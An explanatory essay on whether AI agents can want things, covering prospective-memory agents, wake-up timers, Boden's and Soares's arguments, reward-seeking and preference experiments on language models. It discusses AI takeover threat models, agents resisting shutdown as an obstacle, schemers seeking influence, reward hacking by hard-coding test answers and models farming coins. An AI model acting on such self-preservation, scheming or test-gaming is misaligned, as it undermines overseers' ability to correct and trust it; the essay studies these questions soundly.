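Liu and Gabriel describe three typical failures. In one run, GPT-5.4 did an errand that was obvious from the scene but missed another due at the same time, which it had learned about on an earlier day. In the second, Qwen3-32B had received a message moving a task to 11:00. It checked the clock at the right time and took the routine medication that was also due, but missed the rescheduled task. In the third, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never checked the library's list, the only place the cue appeared.

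Where the third kind of failure was possible, it was by far the most common. With the optional nudge, the agents completed 54.7% of the tasks that required checking the clock but only 10.0% of those that required checking another source. They completed no more than 16.7% of the latter under any arrangement.

Frequent nudges made the agents check more often, but also made them act when nothing was due. With a nudge every 30 minutes, they completed 15.8% of the tasks that depended on a source other than the clock, but their wrong actions more than doubled. The specialist agents checked their sources 1,661 times, compared with 106 for the agents with no help, and still did worse overall. A general push to act evidently doesn't make up for not knowing which task is due.

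That is some evidence against making agents more restless, but it isn't a test of a deficit signal. The nudges named sources worth checking and came at fixed intervals, whether or not any task was outstanding. A signal that stayed on while a particular task was unfinished might have done better.

The to-do list is closer to such a signal. It reduced wrong actions by a third, but agents that used it completed fewer of the tasks from earlier days than agents without it. One possible reason is that Liu and Gabriel limited the list to five items and told the agents to keep the most urgent or likely ones. A deferred goal, such as an errand for Thursday, could easily drop off the list on Tuesday because it was not yet urgent.

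### Pending, ready and issued

Later systems give each intention its own record. In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) store the condition that should trigger the intention, the action to take, and whether the intention is pending, done or cancelled. Ordinary program code keeps the records in order and checks the clock, while the language model interprets messages and events. If a condition depends on a hidden source, such as an inbox, the system keeps the intention on a list of things to check.

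This raised DeepSeek-Chat's score on Liu and Gabriel's simulated week from 67.7% to 82.9%. The share of tasks from earlier days that it missed fell from 57.1% to zero. The score of Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a phone, rose from 4.2% to 66.2%.

Zhao and Wu also tried six memory systems that store notes about the past and retrieve whatever seems relevant. With DeepSeek-Chat, all six scored between 46.5% and 58.3%, lower than the model scored with no added memory. A note about an errand can be relevant long before the errand is due, and can stay relevant after someone has cancelled it.

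They call their 82.9% a new state of the art and compare it with 65.1%, the average of eight mostly weaker agents. GPT-5.4's 79.1% is a fairer comparison, and their result still beats it. With Qwen3-8B, however, their system scored 57.2%, well below the 71.9% Liu and Gabriel reported for that model with an optional nudge. Either the nudge suits this model unusually well or one of the runs was lucky.

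In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the process differently. An intention is *pending* while the agent still means to carry it out, *ready* when the situation justifies acting on it, and *issued* once the agent has taken the action. For example, a user might ask an agent to share some slides after their manager approves them. The intention is then pending. A conversation about revising the slides is relevant to it but doesn't make it ready, whereas a notice of approval does. Even then, the agent may not act immediately if it has reached its limit on actions for that step.

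At each step, the PRO-MEMORY system chooses some pending intentions to examine. For each, it decides whether to act, wait, look for a missing fact, or record that someone has already met the goal or withdrawn it. Once the agent has issued a one-off action, the system removes the intention so that it can't prompt the action again. If the agent has only proposed the action, the system keeps the intention.

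In one case from the simulated week, the agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time. PRO-MEMORY waited, then dropped the intention when a message cancelled the call. Two rival memory systems retrieved the request early and proposed calling too soon, and one of them proposed the call again after the cancellation.

Across five models, PRO-MEMORY averaged 73.2% on the simulated week, compared with 47.9% without any memory and 69.5% for the best rival, in which a separate agent decides when to issue reminders. On ProactiveBench, a test of offering unrequested help, it averaged 72.3% against 62.1% for the same rival. But for some models PRO-MEMORY also learned from feedback on earlier days, which its rivals didn't get. In repeated tests on three models, its lead on the simulated week was 3.9 points with this feedback and 1.9 points without it.

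Bei and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Deleting pending intentions at every new event reduced the score by only about 2 points on each of the two models they tested, far less than we would expect if a standing record of those intentions were essential. With one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, replacing each intention's supporting evidence with the most recent observations reduced the score by 8.5 points and more than doubled the rate of false alarms.

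Deleting an intention removed only one copy of the information, because the part of the system that chose actions could still read earlier messages and the menu still listed the errands. The experiment suggests that, once the information is available somewhere, the main difficulty is judging whether it is time to act. It doesn't show that the agents could manage without any record.

### Waking an agent up

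A language model does nothing between calls, so a deployed agent can't check for unfinished work until something calls it. Developers solve this with timers and event triggers, as their documentation describes.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can repeat an instruction at a fixed interval or let the model choose each wait, from one minute to one hour. The model picks short waits when, for example, a build is about to finish, and longer ones when nothing is pending. If the user gives no instruction, a default one tells the agent to continue any unfinished work, then to deal with comments and failed tests on the current code changes, and to look for bugs or simplify code when nothing else is pending. That last task is much like the warehouse robot's tidying. The timer gives the agent regular chances to act on a low-ranking goal, but the agent does so only when the other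 work is finished.

An event can start the agent, just as a timer can. Anthropic lets users run cloud tasks that start, without needing a schedule, when another program sends a request or when someone proposes a change to a shared code repository.

OpenClaw, an assistant that people connect to their chat apps, wakes its model every 30 minutes by default and tells it to read a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code and the user sees nothing. The program skips the wake-up if the checklist exists but is empty. Users can give each item its own interval, such as checking for urgent emails every 30 minutes and the calendar every two hours. The program then wakes the model only when at least one item is due.

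The designers seem at least as worried about unnecessary action as about inaction. OpenClaw's default instruction tells the model not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. Claude Code's default instruction forbids it to start new initiatives, and its recurring tasks expire after seven days so that a forgotten one can't run for ever. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar timer with a "don't-invent-work guard", which tells the agent to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. These rules suggest that a model woken when it has no task may well find one anyway, as the agents in the simulated week did when they were nudged often.

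### Is a to-do list with a timer a deficit signal?

An entry on a to-do list counts as a standing deficit signal if the agent reads the list and removes the entry when the job is done. A timer on its own doesn't, because it runs the same way whether or not anything is missing. If a plan fails, the entry stays on the list, while the timer runs just as it would have if the plan had succeeded.

| What prompts the job | If the agent is busy at the time | If someone else has already done the job |
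|---|---|---|
| A one-time reminder in Claude Code | It waits, fires once and deletes itself | It fires anyway |
| A recurring check in Claude Code | It fires once when the agent is free, however many checks the agent has missed | It keeps firing until someone cancels it or it expires |
| An entry on a checklist | It stays on the list | It stays until the agent finds out |
| A weight that grows with neglect | It keeps growing | It stops growing if the system can detect that the job is done |

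A recurring check has a small deficit signal of its own, because once the check is due, it stays due until the agent carries it out. OpenClaw works similarly, since it updates an item's last-check time only after a wake-up finishes normally. But in both cases the signal tracks only whether the check was done, so an agent can look at the inbox every half hour, on schedule, and leave the same email unanswered for a month.

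Together, the list and the timer work like a simple deficit signal. The entry records that the job is undone, and the timer makes the agent read it at regular intervals. Repeated readings don't increase the pressure to do the job, because the entry stays the same unless the agent or its designers add a date or a count of failed attempts. If another job is always worth more, the agent will never do the deferred one. If the deferred job is worth doing when its moment comes, one effective reminder at that moment is enough, and the agent doesn't need to feel the job's absence or give it more weight in the meantime.

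Claude Code also has a command that keeps a session working turn after turn towards a condition. This is closer to hunger, since an unmet condition, rather than a clock, keeps the agent going.

Whether any of these signals are internal depends on what counts as part of the agent. Between wake-ups, the language model's weights are the same whether or not a job is outstanding. Only a file and a scheduler's records persist. If they count as part of the agent, it has a standing signal in the broad sense, as the warehouse robot does when it keeps a list of unfinished jobs. If only the model counts, the signal is in the agent's surroundings. If someone deletes the entry recording that the label is out of date, nothing will bring the job back until the agent happens to see the label, even if the model, when asked, would still rate an accurate label above an old one.

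## Whether a system without needs can want anything

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, thought that a computer could follow goals without any of them mattering to it. In *Robot says*, an essay adapted from her June 2018 lecture on why computers can't care about anything, she argued that the obstacle to all-powerful AI is computers' lack of needs, cravings and desires, which more intelligence wouldn't remove. Giving an agent a to-do list with a timer wouldn't have changed her mind, because the list records which jobs are undone but the agent is no worse off if they stay that way.

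### Boden's argument

Boden (2018), in *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, gave everything in this argument except the final conclusion, which comes from the essay:

Premise 1: Only an agent with needs can care about anything.

Premise 2: An agent has real goals only if it accepts them in relation to its needs.

Premise 3: Computers have no needs.

Preliminary conclusion: Nothing matters to a computer, and it has no real goals.

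Final conclusion: Computers will not want to take over.

The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her as writing that robots "certainly won't want to" take over, because a computer's goals are "empty of feeling".

For needs, she used the psychologist Abraham Maslow's list, which runs from food and safety through love and esteem to self-fulfilment. In one of her examples, a man queues for a loaf of rye bread. He might be hungry, hoping to impress a guest with cucumber sandwiches, or planning to test the bread for the fungus that causes ergot poisoning. So unlike Hull, she could explain the purchase without assuming that the man was short of food.

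The critical blog post *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018) quotes her defence of the third premise. She wrote that needs belong to systems that exist autonomously, which means living organisms, whereas a program either works or doesn't. The program AlphaGo felt no satisfaction when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but Garry Kasparov was devastated when a computer beat him at chess in 1997. She added that one can always explain a computer's goals by some person's goals.

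Boden's last point doesn't help her much, because people also get their goals from elsewhere. Evolution gave them hunger and, as she says, they inherit many other goals from their culture. If a goal that comes from elsewhere can still be a person's own, the difference between people and computers has to lie in the needs.

The blog's reply is that an AI might need things without wanting them. The warehouse robot, for example, stops without electricity. Boden could answer that only its owners need it to run, and that a robot with a flat battery has lost nothing. Grass is a harder case because it is alive and needs water, but few people think it cares whether it rains. So having needs isn't enough for caring, although Boden could still be right that caring requires them.

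Boden's final conclusion needs more support than the rest. In Oxford University Press' *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (2016), she accepted that AI could probably surpass human intelligence in principle. She told the British Academy in an interview that robots wouldn't take over, both because they wouldn't be intelligent enough and because they wouldn't want to. If the first reason is wrong, her reassurance depends entirely on what "want" means.

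Her essay opens with John Marcher, from Henry James's *The Beast in the Jungle*, who treats his friend May Bartram with dutiful consideration for years. Only at the end does the reader learn that she never really mattered to him. Boden compares him to AI systems, for which nothing matters. But Marcher also illustrates the difficulty, because it would have been wrong to infer from his indifference that he would do nothing for May. Boden could reply that Marcher's own needs moved him to act, but that wouldn't explain why a machine without needs couldn't act.

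### Giving a machine something to lose

If caring requires needs, one could try to build a machine that has them. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed this in their 2019 paper *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They observed that researchers tend to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and not to ask whose goals they are. In their view, an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should aim to preserve itself, as organisms do by regulating their bodies. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* summarises the plan as building a robot that can sense danger to its existence and would then have to develop feelings to guide it towards survival.

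"Have to" seems too strong. The homeostatic agents described earlier keep simulated bodies going with a drive and a learning rule, and the warehouse robot can recharge by reading a gauge. If this kind of regulation is enough for something to matter to a machine, some computers already have needs and Boden's third premise is false. If it isn't enough, a vulnerable body alone won't make anything matter to the machine. Man and Damasio say that today's robots don't represent their internal states in a way that would let them experience those states, so they seem to consider the experience essential. There is no agreed test for whether a machine has it.

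Their design would also make Boden's final conclusion much less reassuring, because a robot that protects its own existence has a direct reason to resist being shut down, whether or not it feels anything.

Harvey (2024) divides a century of AI research into work inspired by computation and work inspired by living, self-regulating systems, and credits the latter with making deep learning possible. But he thinks researchers have framed their problems almost entirely in computational terms, as building tools for people to use. Such tools have no agency or motivations of their own, so any blame for the risks falls on the users. This describes what people have built so far, and leaves open whether they could build systems with motivations of their own. Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, starts from a similar contrast between machines and organisms, but worries that digital systems could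 develop the agency of organisms without being especially intelligent.

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Eric Drexler gives a reason to expect no survival drive in today's systems. Evolution acts on whole organisms that have to survive, whereas developers select parameters, architectures and training methods for task performance, not for an individual system's persistence. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, similarly separates the deep, constant drives of evolved creatures from the narrow targets of programs, and says that an AI system will sit there until the end of time if nobody asks it anything. That is true of a bare language model, but a timer can start one without anyone asking a question.

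Drexler's point is a good reason not to expect a chatbot to fear death, but it doesn't rule out self-preservation as a means to something else. The warehouse robot prefers to stay switched on so that it can make its deliveries, although nobody selected it for survival.

### Wanting as steering past obstacles

Nate Soares uses a definition of wanting that leaves out needs and feelings. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. In an example he borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start talking about a blender's goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

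This kind of wanting comes in degrees. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays wants checkmate in this sense, but it may be unable to deal with anything outside the game.

Soares argues that long tasks require an agent to keep returning to its target after setbacks. Suppose a job has 100 stages and each has a 5% chance of a setback. An agent that never recovers from a setback finishes the job about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). An agent that recovers from nine setbacks in ten fails at only 0.5% of the stages it reaches, and finishes about 61% of the time. Almost all of the difference comes from returning to the target after something goes wrong. To do that, the agent needs only some way of checking where it is and choosing what to do next, not Locke's uneasiness.

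Soares also claims, with less argument, that an AI may end up wanting something other than what its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people came to want good meals, warmth and admiration, and they invented birth control. He warns that if an AI is good at overcoming obstacles and has learned the wrong goal, people who try to shut it down become another obstacle.

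Omohundro (2008) argued that a sophisticated AI will choose the actions it believes most likely to meet its goals, and will therefore be "highly motivated" to improve itself. Boden objected that this begs the question, because it assumes that AI systems can care about their goals. But the argument doesn't need that assumption. A planner can rank actions by how well they serve a target without caring about the target, and it will improve itself whenever self-improvement ranks highest.

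Whether such actions do rank highest is a separate issue. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* challenges mathematical results that others have used to argue that agents with many different goals will seek power. The dispute is about which actions serve which goals, so the challenge would apply equally to an agent with strong feelings.

### Answering a question without pursuing the outcome

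Christiano replied under Soares's post that a system can be good at saying which action would bring about X without wanting X. A chemist, for example, can explain how to make a poison without wanting anyone poisoned. Christiano's test is to ask the same system how to bring about Y. If it answers that question just as well, it may only be good at working out which actions lead to which outcomes.

A defender of Soares quoted an earlier comment in which Soares said that for hard problems nobody can write out the whole answer in advance. Someone planning 20 experiments with two possible results each would have to work out what each of about a million (2²⁰) sequences of results meant. In practice, something has to keep thinking as the results come in. On this view, calling that system an "oracle" that only answers questions doesn't make it any safer.

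But a user can ask the oracle a new question after each result. Another participant imagined training an AI for a six-month project by having a person review each hour of its work and rate how promising it looked. That AI would be more likely to want good ratings than project success. The participant compared such systems to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps redirecting them towards a long-term goal. Training on hourly ratings may be less efficient than training on final results, though final results are hard to collect.

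 Something has to keep returning to the target, but it could be the person or program that asks the questions.

### Where the wanting is

In a language-model agent, a surrounding program often tells the model to make a plan, criticise it, carry out a step and report back, and then repeats the cycle. One critic predicted that most of the agency of such systems would come from this loop and not from the model. Others pointed out that engineers write the loop and the prompt, and could at that time read the agent's intermediate goals in its written reasoning and change them.

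Soares's defenders replied that a model and its program together still form a system that wants things. If that system gets round every obstacle to an outcome, they argued, it makes little practical difference which part makes it persist. One of them added that Soares had linked long tasks to wanting, but had not claimed that the wanting would be hidden or beyond control.

Christiano thought this turned a disputed claim into a matter of definition. If an AI "wants" X only in the sense that it pursues X when prompted, its users can change what it wants with a new prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous usually assume that people can't do this, or can't find out what the system wants. He accused Soares of switching between this sense of "wants" and the one those arguments rely on. He expected more capable systems to want things, probably reward or something that went along with reward in training.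 But he tied this to getting high reward in many different situations, not to long tasks in particular.

The critics accepted that their reassurance would weaken if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning instead of from imitating people and from engineers' instructions. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so the fact that a person wrote the prompt is now weaker evidence that the system is pursuing only what the prompt contains.

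A later review under the post lists other ways to avoid the problem. An AI might want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and might choose integrity when the two conflict. Its developers might shape its aims so that betraying people never looked attractive to it. People could also decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own.

### What a 16-hour task shows

In 2023, Soares treated AI's weakness at long tasks and its lack of want-like behaviour as more or less the same fact. If he was right, the two should have changed together.

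Performance has improved. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which came out eight months before Soares's post. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, more than 250 times as long. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

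The 16 hours are a person's working time, so the figure doesn't mean that the model worked for 16 hours. But a model probably couldn't complete such tasks without recovering from many mistakes. That is some evidence of wanting in Soares's sense, at least during the task.

A long time horizon on task evaluations is much weaker evidence that a model has aims of its own than that it can pursue a target it is given. The evaluators choose the tasks, and a model that does well on all of them has pursued whichever target they set. An adaptable tool of the kind Christiano describes would get the same score. The time horizon also doesn't show whether the model would stop if someone withdrew the task, or whether it would favour the same outcome under a different prompt.

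In 2023, Soares could say that language models showed few wants because they couldn't yet do long tasks. That explanation no longer works for a model with a horizon of 16 hours. Evidence that such a model had persistent aims beyond its instructions would count against his critics, while a lack of such aims would count against his further claim about unintended targets.

The participants struggled to agree on a better test. One gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. He was 85% confident that, if AI could do this, a system "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could. Others answered that nobody had said how to measure "tool-like". Since that was what they disagreed about, the novels couldn't have settled the question, however good they were.

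### Two questions about wanting

Boden mainly asks whether anything matters to a system, and Soares asks whether the system will pursue outcomes. The answers can come apart in both directions:

| | Does anything matter to it? | Does it pursue outcomes past obstacles? |
|---|---|---|
| A hungry mouse | Presumably | Yes |
| Strawson's Weather Watchers | Yes, by stipulation | No, they can't act |
| A chess program | Not according to Boden | Yes, on the board |
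| An ordinary blender | No | No |

Boden's first premise, that caring requires needs, is about whether things matter to a system, and Soares's post does not refute it. Her third premise, that computers have no needs, is plausible for present computers if only living things have needs, but it would be harder to defend for the machines Man and Damasio hope to build. Together these premises support the claim that nothing matters to a computer.

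The second premise mixes up the two questions. If a "real" goal is one the agent cares about, computers without needs have no real goals, but they may still steer towards outcomes. If it is anything an agent reliably steers towards, the premise is false, because a chess program has one. Either way, the final conclusion holds only in the sense that computers won't *care* about taking over. To conclude that they won't try, Boden would need to show that only a system that cares can pursue an outcome despite obstacles.

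Her argument better supports the practical conclusions she drew in the lecture. She thought that true collaboration between people and AI was impossible, and that AI would be largely unsuitable where a relationship between people is crucial. If a lonely person needs somebody who cares about them, it matters a great deal whether the machine does. The philosopher John Haugeland started from the same point and warned against trusting computers with decisions about life and death, because "Computers don't give a damn" (quoted in Epoché Magazine, 2023).

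Soares's definition does not establish whether a system deserves concern. Nor does it imply that a system pursuing a task will resist shutdown. That also requires that the system keep its target after being ordered to stop, and that no stronger preference, such as one for obeying the order, outweigh that target.

His test also suits strong preferences better than weak ones. The warehouse robot will drive round a crate to make a delivery, but the same crate in the east aisle is enough to send it west. By Soares's test, it wants to deliver and hardly wants to go east. Its preference for tidying when idle doesn't show either while orders keep coming. Someone who looked only for stubborn pursuit would miss both preferences. To find them, they would have to give the robot a choice where almost nothing else was at stake.

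## Mild preferences in today's language models

Researchers can offer a language model thousands of choices in which almost nothing else is at stake, so its mild preferences should be easier to find than the warehouse robot's. The interpretation of those choices depends partly on whether a model trained with reward is a reward maximiser. A reward maximiser will act on any difference in value that it can detect, but for other models researchers have to test whether a mild preference leads to action.

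### Does reward become the goal?

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward usually doesn't become the goal of the system it trains. In the training methods he had in mind, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its tendency to spot rubbish and pick it up. This can happen without the robot knowing about the button or wanting anyone to press it. If it later learned how the button worked, it might still have no reason to seize it.

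Turner's test is whether an agent reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. The two normally come together in training, so behaviour there can't show which one the agent prefers. Models often cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. This is called reward hacking, though a model whose only goal was to pass the tests would do the same. When Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function, Claude almost never edited it.

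Critics replied that some programs, such as those that plan moves in board games, do search for whatever scores highest. Turner later accepted that he had overlooked the fact that language models are trained on text about reward long before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore already be present for reinforcement learning to strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

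A model could also have a mild preference for reward. Turner expected generally intelligent agents to value reward a little, but less than the things they had learned to pursue. Such an agent would take extra reward only when this didn't interfere with the task.

### Three robots with the same training

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a *behavioural selection model* of where an AI system's motives come from. The model is a way to work out which patterns of thought would produce actions that cause training to keep those patterns. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds that would do well. *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or the influence after training that comes with it. *Schemers* want that influence as a means to some other long-term goal. *Kludges* are bundles of narrower aims that happened to coincide with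 reward in training, such as pleasing the user.

Suppose three warehouse robots have all learned to go east because the east route brought slightly more reward. One is a fitness-seeker, which goes east for the reward. Another is a kludge, which goes east because it likes the wide aisles there. The third is a schemer, which goes east because good results will get it put in charge of more robots. Nobody could tell them apart during training. If the designers then moved the bonus to the west route without retraining the robots, the fitness-seeker would switch as soon as it found out, and the kludge would keep going east. The schemer's choice would depend on whether it thought its results still mattered.

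The follow-up concedes that the model leaves out an AI system's own reflection, which might turn out to be the main source of its motives. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* starts instead from the idea that a language model simulates a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what the system does. A mild preference for poetry over spreadsheets could then be a trait of the character, even if no trainer rewarded it. Anthropic leaves open whether later training also gives the system goals beyond the character's, and whether the account will still apply as the amount of that training grows.

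An agent that does not maximise reward can still act on a tiny difference in value, but the mathematics of reward maximisation no longer predicts what a particular model will do. A small difference in reward during training may have produced a firm habit, as can happen when training normalises advantages, or it may have had no effect. Researchers therefore have to measure the model's preferences directly.

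### Choices between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the preferences of 23 language models. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot. They repeatedly showed each model two descriptions and asked which outcome it would prefer. From the answers they estimated a *utility* for each outcome, a number that represents how strongly the model favours it.

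Models don't always give the same answer, so each utility is a bell curve with a mean and a variance. The chance that the model prefers x to y is

Φ((mean of x − mean of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose two means are 0.1 apart. If both variances are 1, the model picks the better outcome 52.8% of the time. If both are 0.01, it does so 76% of the time. The variances therefore play much the same part as the temperature in the robot's softmax rule, and can hide a small gap.

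Larger models gave more consistent answers. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

Mild preferences are harder to see because models may choose by label when two outcomes are close. GPT-4o tended to pick whichever outcome was labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whichever was labelled B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it. They asked every question in both orders and averaged the answers, so always picking A counted as an even split. The fitted utilities then predicted the models' other choices better, which supports their interpretation.

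A model that nearly always picks option A, whichever outcome is listed there, could still slightly prefer one of the outcomes. Suppose a model sees a pair ten times in each order. When x is option A, it picks A all ten times. When y is option A, it picks A nine times and x once. It has chosen x in 11 of 20 answers, or 55%. A fair coin would come up heads at least 11 times in 20 about 41% of the time, so these answers alone aren't enough to tell a mild preference from none. Comparing x and y with many other outcomes helps, because the utilities are then fitted to all the answers together.

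### From choosing a letter to choosing freely

Choosing between two given options is barely an action. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a museum in Boston. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

This is some evidence that the measured preferences influence what models do in other settings. We can learn little from it about mild preferences, because the score counts every miss the same. A model that saved its second-favourite painting when the top two were almost tied would get the same score as one that saved its least favourite. The misses could be mostly near-ties, in which case the models would follow their strong preferences more than 60% of the time. The choice was also hypothetical, and the model gave up nothing by naming one painting over another, so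 the experiment can't show how much it would take to change its choice.

One way to estimate a price from such answers is to vary the quantities. Mazeika and colleagues gave each good a curve of the form

utility of N units = a × ln N + b

and calculated how many units of one good equal one unit of another. By this measure, GPT-4o traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although they report that the model may deny any such preference if someone asks it directly.

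A mild preference can produce an exchange rate of ten. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries and one curve lies 0.46 above the other. The exchange rate is then e^(0.46 / 0.2), or about 10. If both variances are 1, the model would choose one life in the favoured country over one life in the other only about 63% of the time. A logarithm rises so slowly that it takes many extra lives to make up for a small gap. The bias could still do a lot of harm if someone let the model allocate medical supplies.

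In another test, models chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic discount curve closely and an exponential one poorly, and the hyperbolic fit was better for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that larger models give considerable weight to the future. It could also mean that such a model would keep putting off a job it meant to do, if it acted on these preferences. But the money was imaginary, and the models may just have learned how people answer such questions.

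### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models say they like with what they choose to do, and then put a price on the choices. They tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models have since replaced. They first asked each model 300 times, using three wordings, what it would like to talk about. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often named consciousness, and Sonnet 3.7 often named AI and creativity.

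Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room held letters on the model's own favourite topics. The others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could enter a room, read a letter, go back to the hallway or wait. Its only general instruction described it as an AI agent reading letters.

In a third of the sessions, everything was free. In another third, once the model had read four letters, the program charged it 20 coins to enter the favourite room, 2 for the critical one and 10 for either of the others. The model got 200 coins to spend. In the remaining sessions, the program paid the model 2 coins to enter the favourite room and 20 to enter the critical one. Each model went through each arrangement ten times. The table gives the average share of letters that came from the favourite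 room. An even split would be 25%.

| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs the most | Favourite room pays the least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 acted on their stated preference when nothing opposed it, but Sonnet 3.7 hardly did. It had stated a preference to Tagliabue and Dung, then read almost equal numbers of letters from every room. Its preference may have been only mild, or it may have treated the exercise as a job that required it to cover everything.

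Sonnet 4's preference was stronger than Opus 4's without coins but easier to override. When the program paid for entry, Sonnet 4 read an average of 4.6 critical letters per session and 2.5 on its favourite topics, while Opus 4 still read slightly more letters on its favourite topics (3.6) than critical ones (3.3). When the program charged for entry, Opus 4 read more letters on its favourite topics, 6.0 per session instead of 4.6, but their share fell because its reading of other letters rose by a larger proportion.

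### What a coin is worth

Tagliabue and Dung argue that a room which costs ten times as much as another should lose nearly all its visitors, so a share of around 25% still suggests a strong preference. This argument depends on the coins mattering to the models, and nobody told the models what the coins were for. The coins weren't scarce either, as Opus 4 still had at least 128 of its 200 at the end of every session with a logged balance. Someone with plenty of coins that they can't spend elsewhere might well pay 20 to visit the better room, even if they only slightly prefer it.

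The shares also include the four letters that each model read before payment began. In the paid sessions, Sonnet 4 read about 10 letters, 2.5 of them from its favourite room. If two of those were among the first four, only about 8% of the letters it read after payment began came from that room. Sonnet 4's preference may therefore have come closer to disappearing than the table suggests. Each arrangement used only one set of prices, so the experiment can't show the price at which a model stops acting on its preference.

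The models' reaction to payment is harder to explain as indifference to coins. They were paid for entering a room whether or not they read anything there, and all three sometimes went in and out just to collect coins. Sonnet 3.7 did this for most of its sessions and ended with 1,150 coins on average, although they were of no use to it. In one session, Opus 4 stopped in the hallway and wrote that it had to resist the temptation to accumulate coins.

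The coins Sonnet 3.7 collected were a rising number on the screen, not its training reward, so collecting them doesn't show that it was Turner's reward-seeker. A kludge that had learned to raise any visible score would collect them too. Either way, the model pursued something it had no evident need for, and already having a thousand coins didn't slow it down.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy are dangerous only when an AI system's best way to satisfy them is to get round its developers. Developers could avoid this by giving the system what it wants, much as plentiful food makes hunger a less troublesome motive in people. Hunger stops once an animal has eaten enough, but a preference for a higher score may have no such limit. Developers would then have to offer the system enough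 that cheating isn't worthwhile, without expecting the preference to go away.

Tagliabue and Dung also mention a case outside the laboratory. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a tool for ending abusive conversations, which it described as part of its research on model welfare. A model can use the tool in a single step, so even a mild preference for stopping could lead to action. Without the tool, the same preference would have had to compete with the model's tendency to reply to every message.

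### Emotion patterns inside a model

None of these experiments shows what happens inside a model when it chooses. A preference for one room could come from simply comparing the options, or from some internal state that resembles longing. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives a reason to expect something like the latter. Training pushes models to act like a character with human traits, so they may naturally develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

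In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept can correspond to a pattern in them. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Paper Examines Behavioral Impact of Emotion-Like Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026), the study included patterns for happiness, fear, anger and desperation. The article says these patterns measurably influence the model's output, but that this doesn't imply the model feels the emotions.

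Researchers can test such an influence by *steering*, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern while the model runs and comparing what it writes. In *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025), steering shifted the emotion that models expressed when they rewrote texts in several languages. The shift was roughly 50% on average in Hindi, the weakest language, and above 80% for German theatre texts. These results show good control over tone, but not that steering can make a model try harder to get something.

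Of the patterns InfoQ lists, desperation looks most like a deficit signal, since people become desperate when they badly need something and can't get it. To count as a standing deficit signal, the pattern would have to track something missing from the model's own task and make the model more likely to pursue it. But a pattern for the concept of desperation could also be active when nothing is missing from the model's own task, for instance when the model is summarising a novel about a shipwreck.

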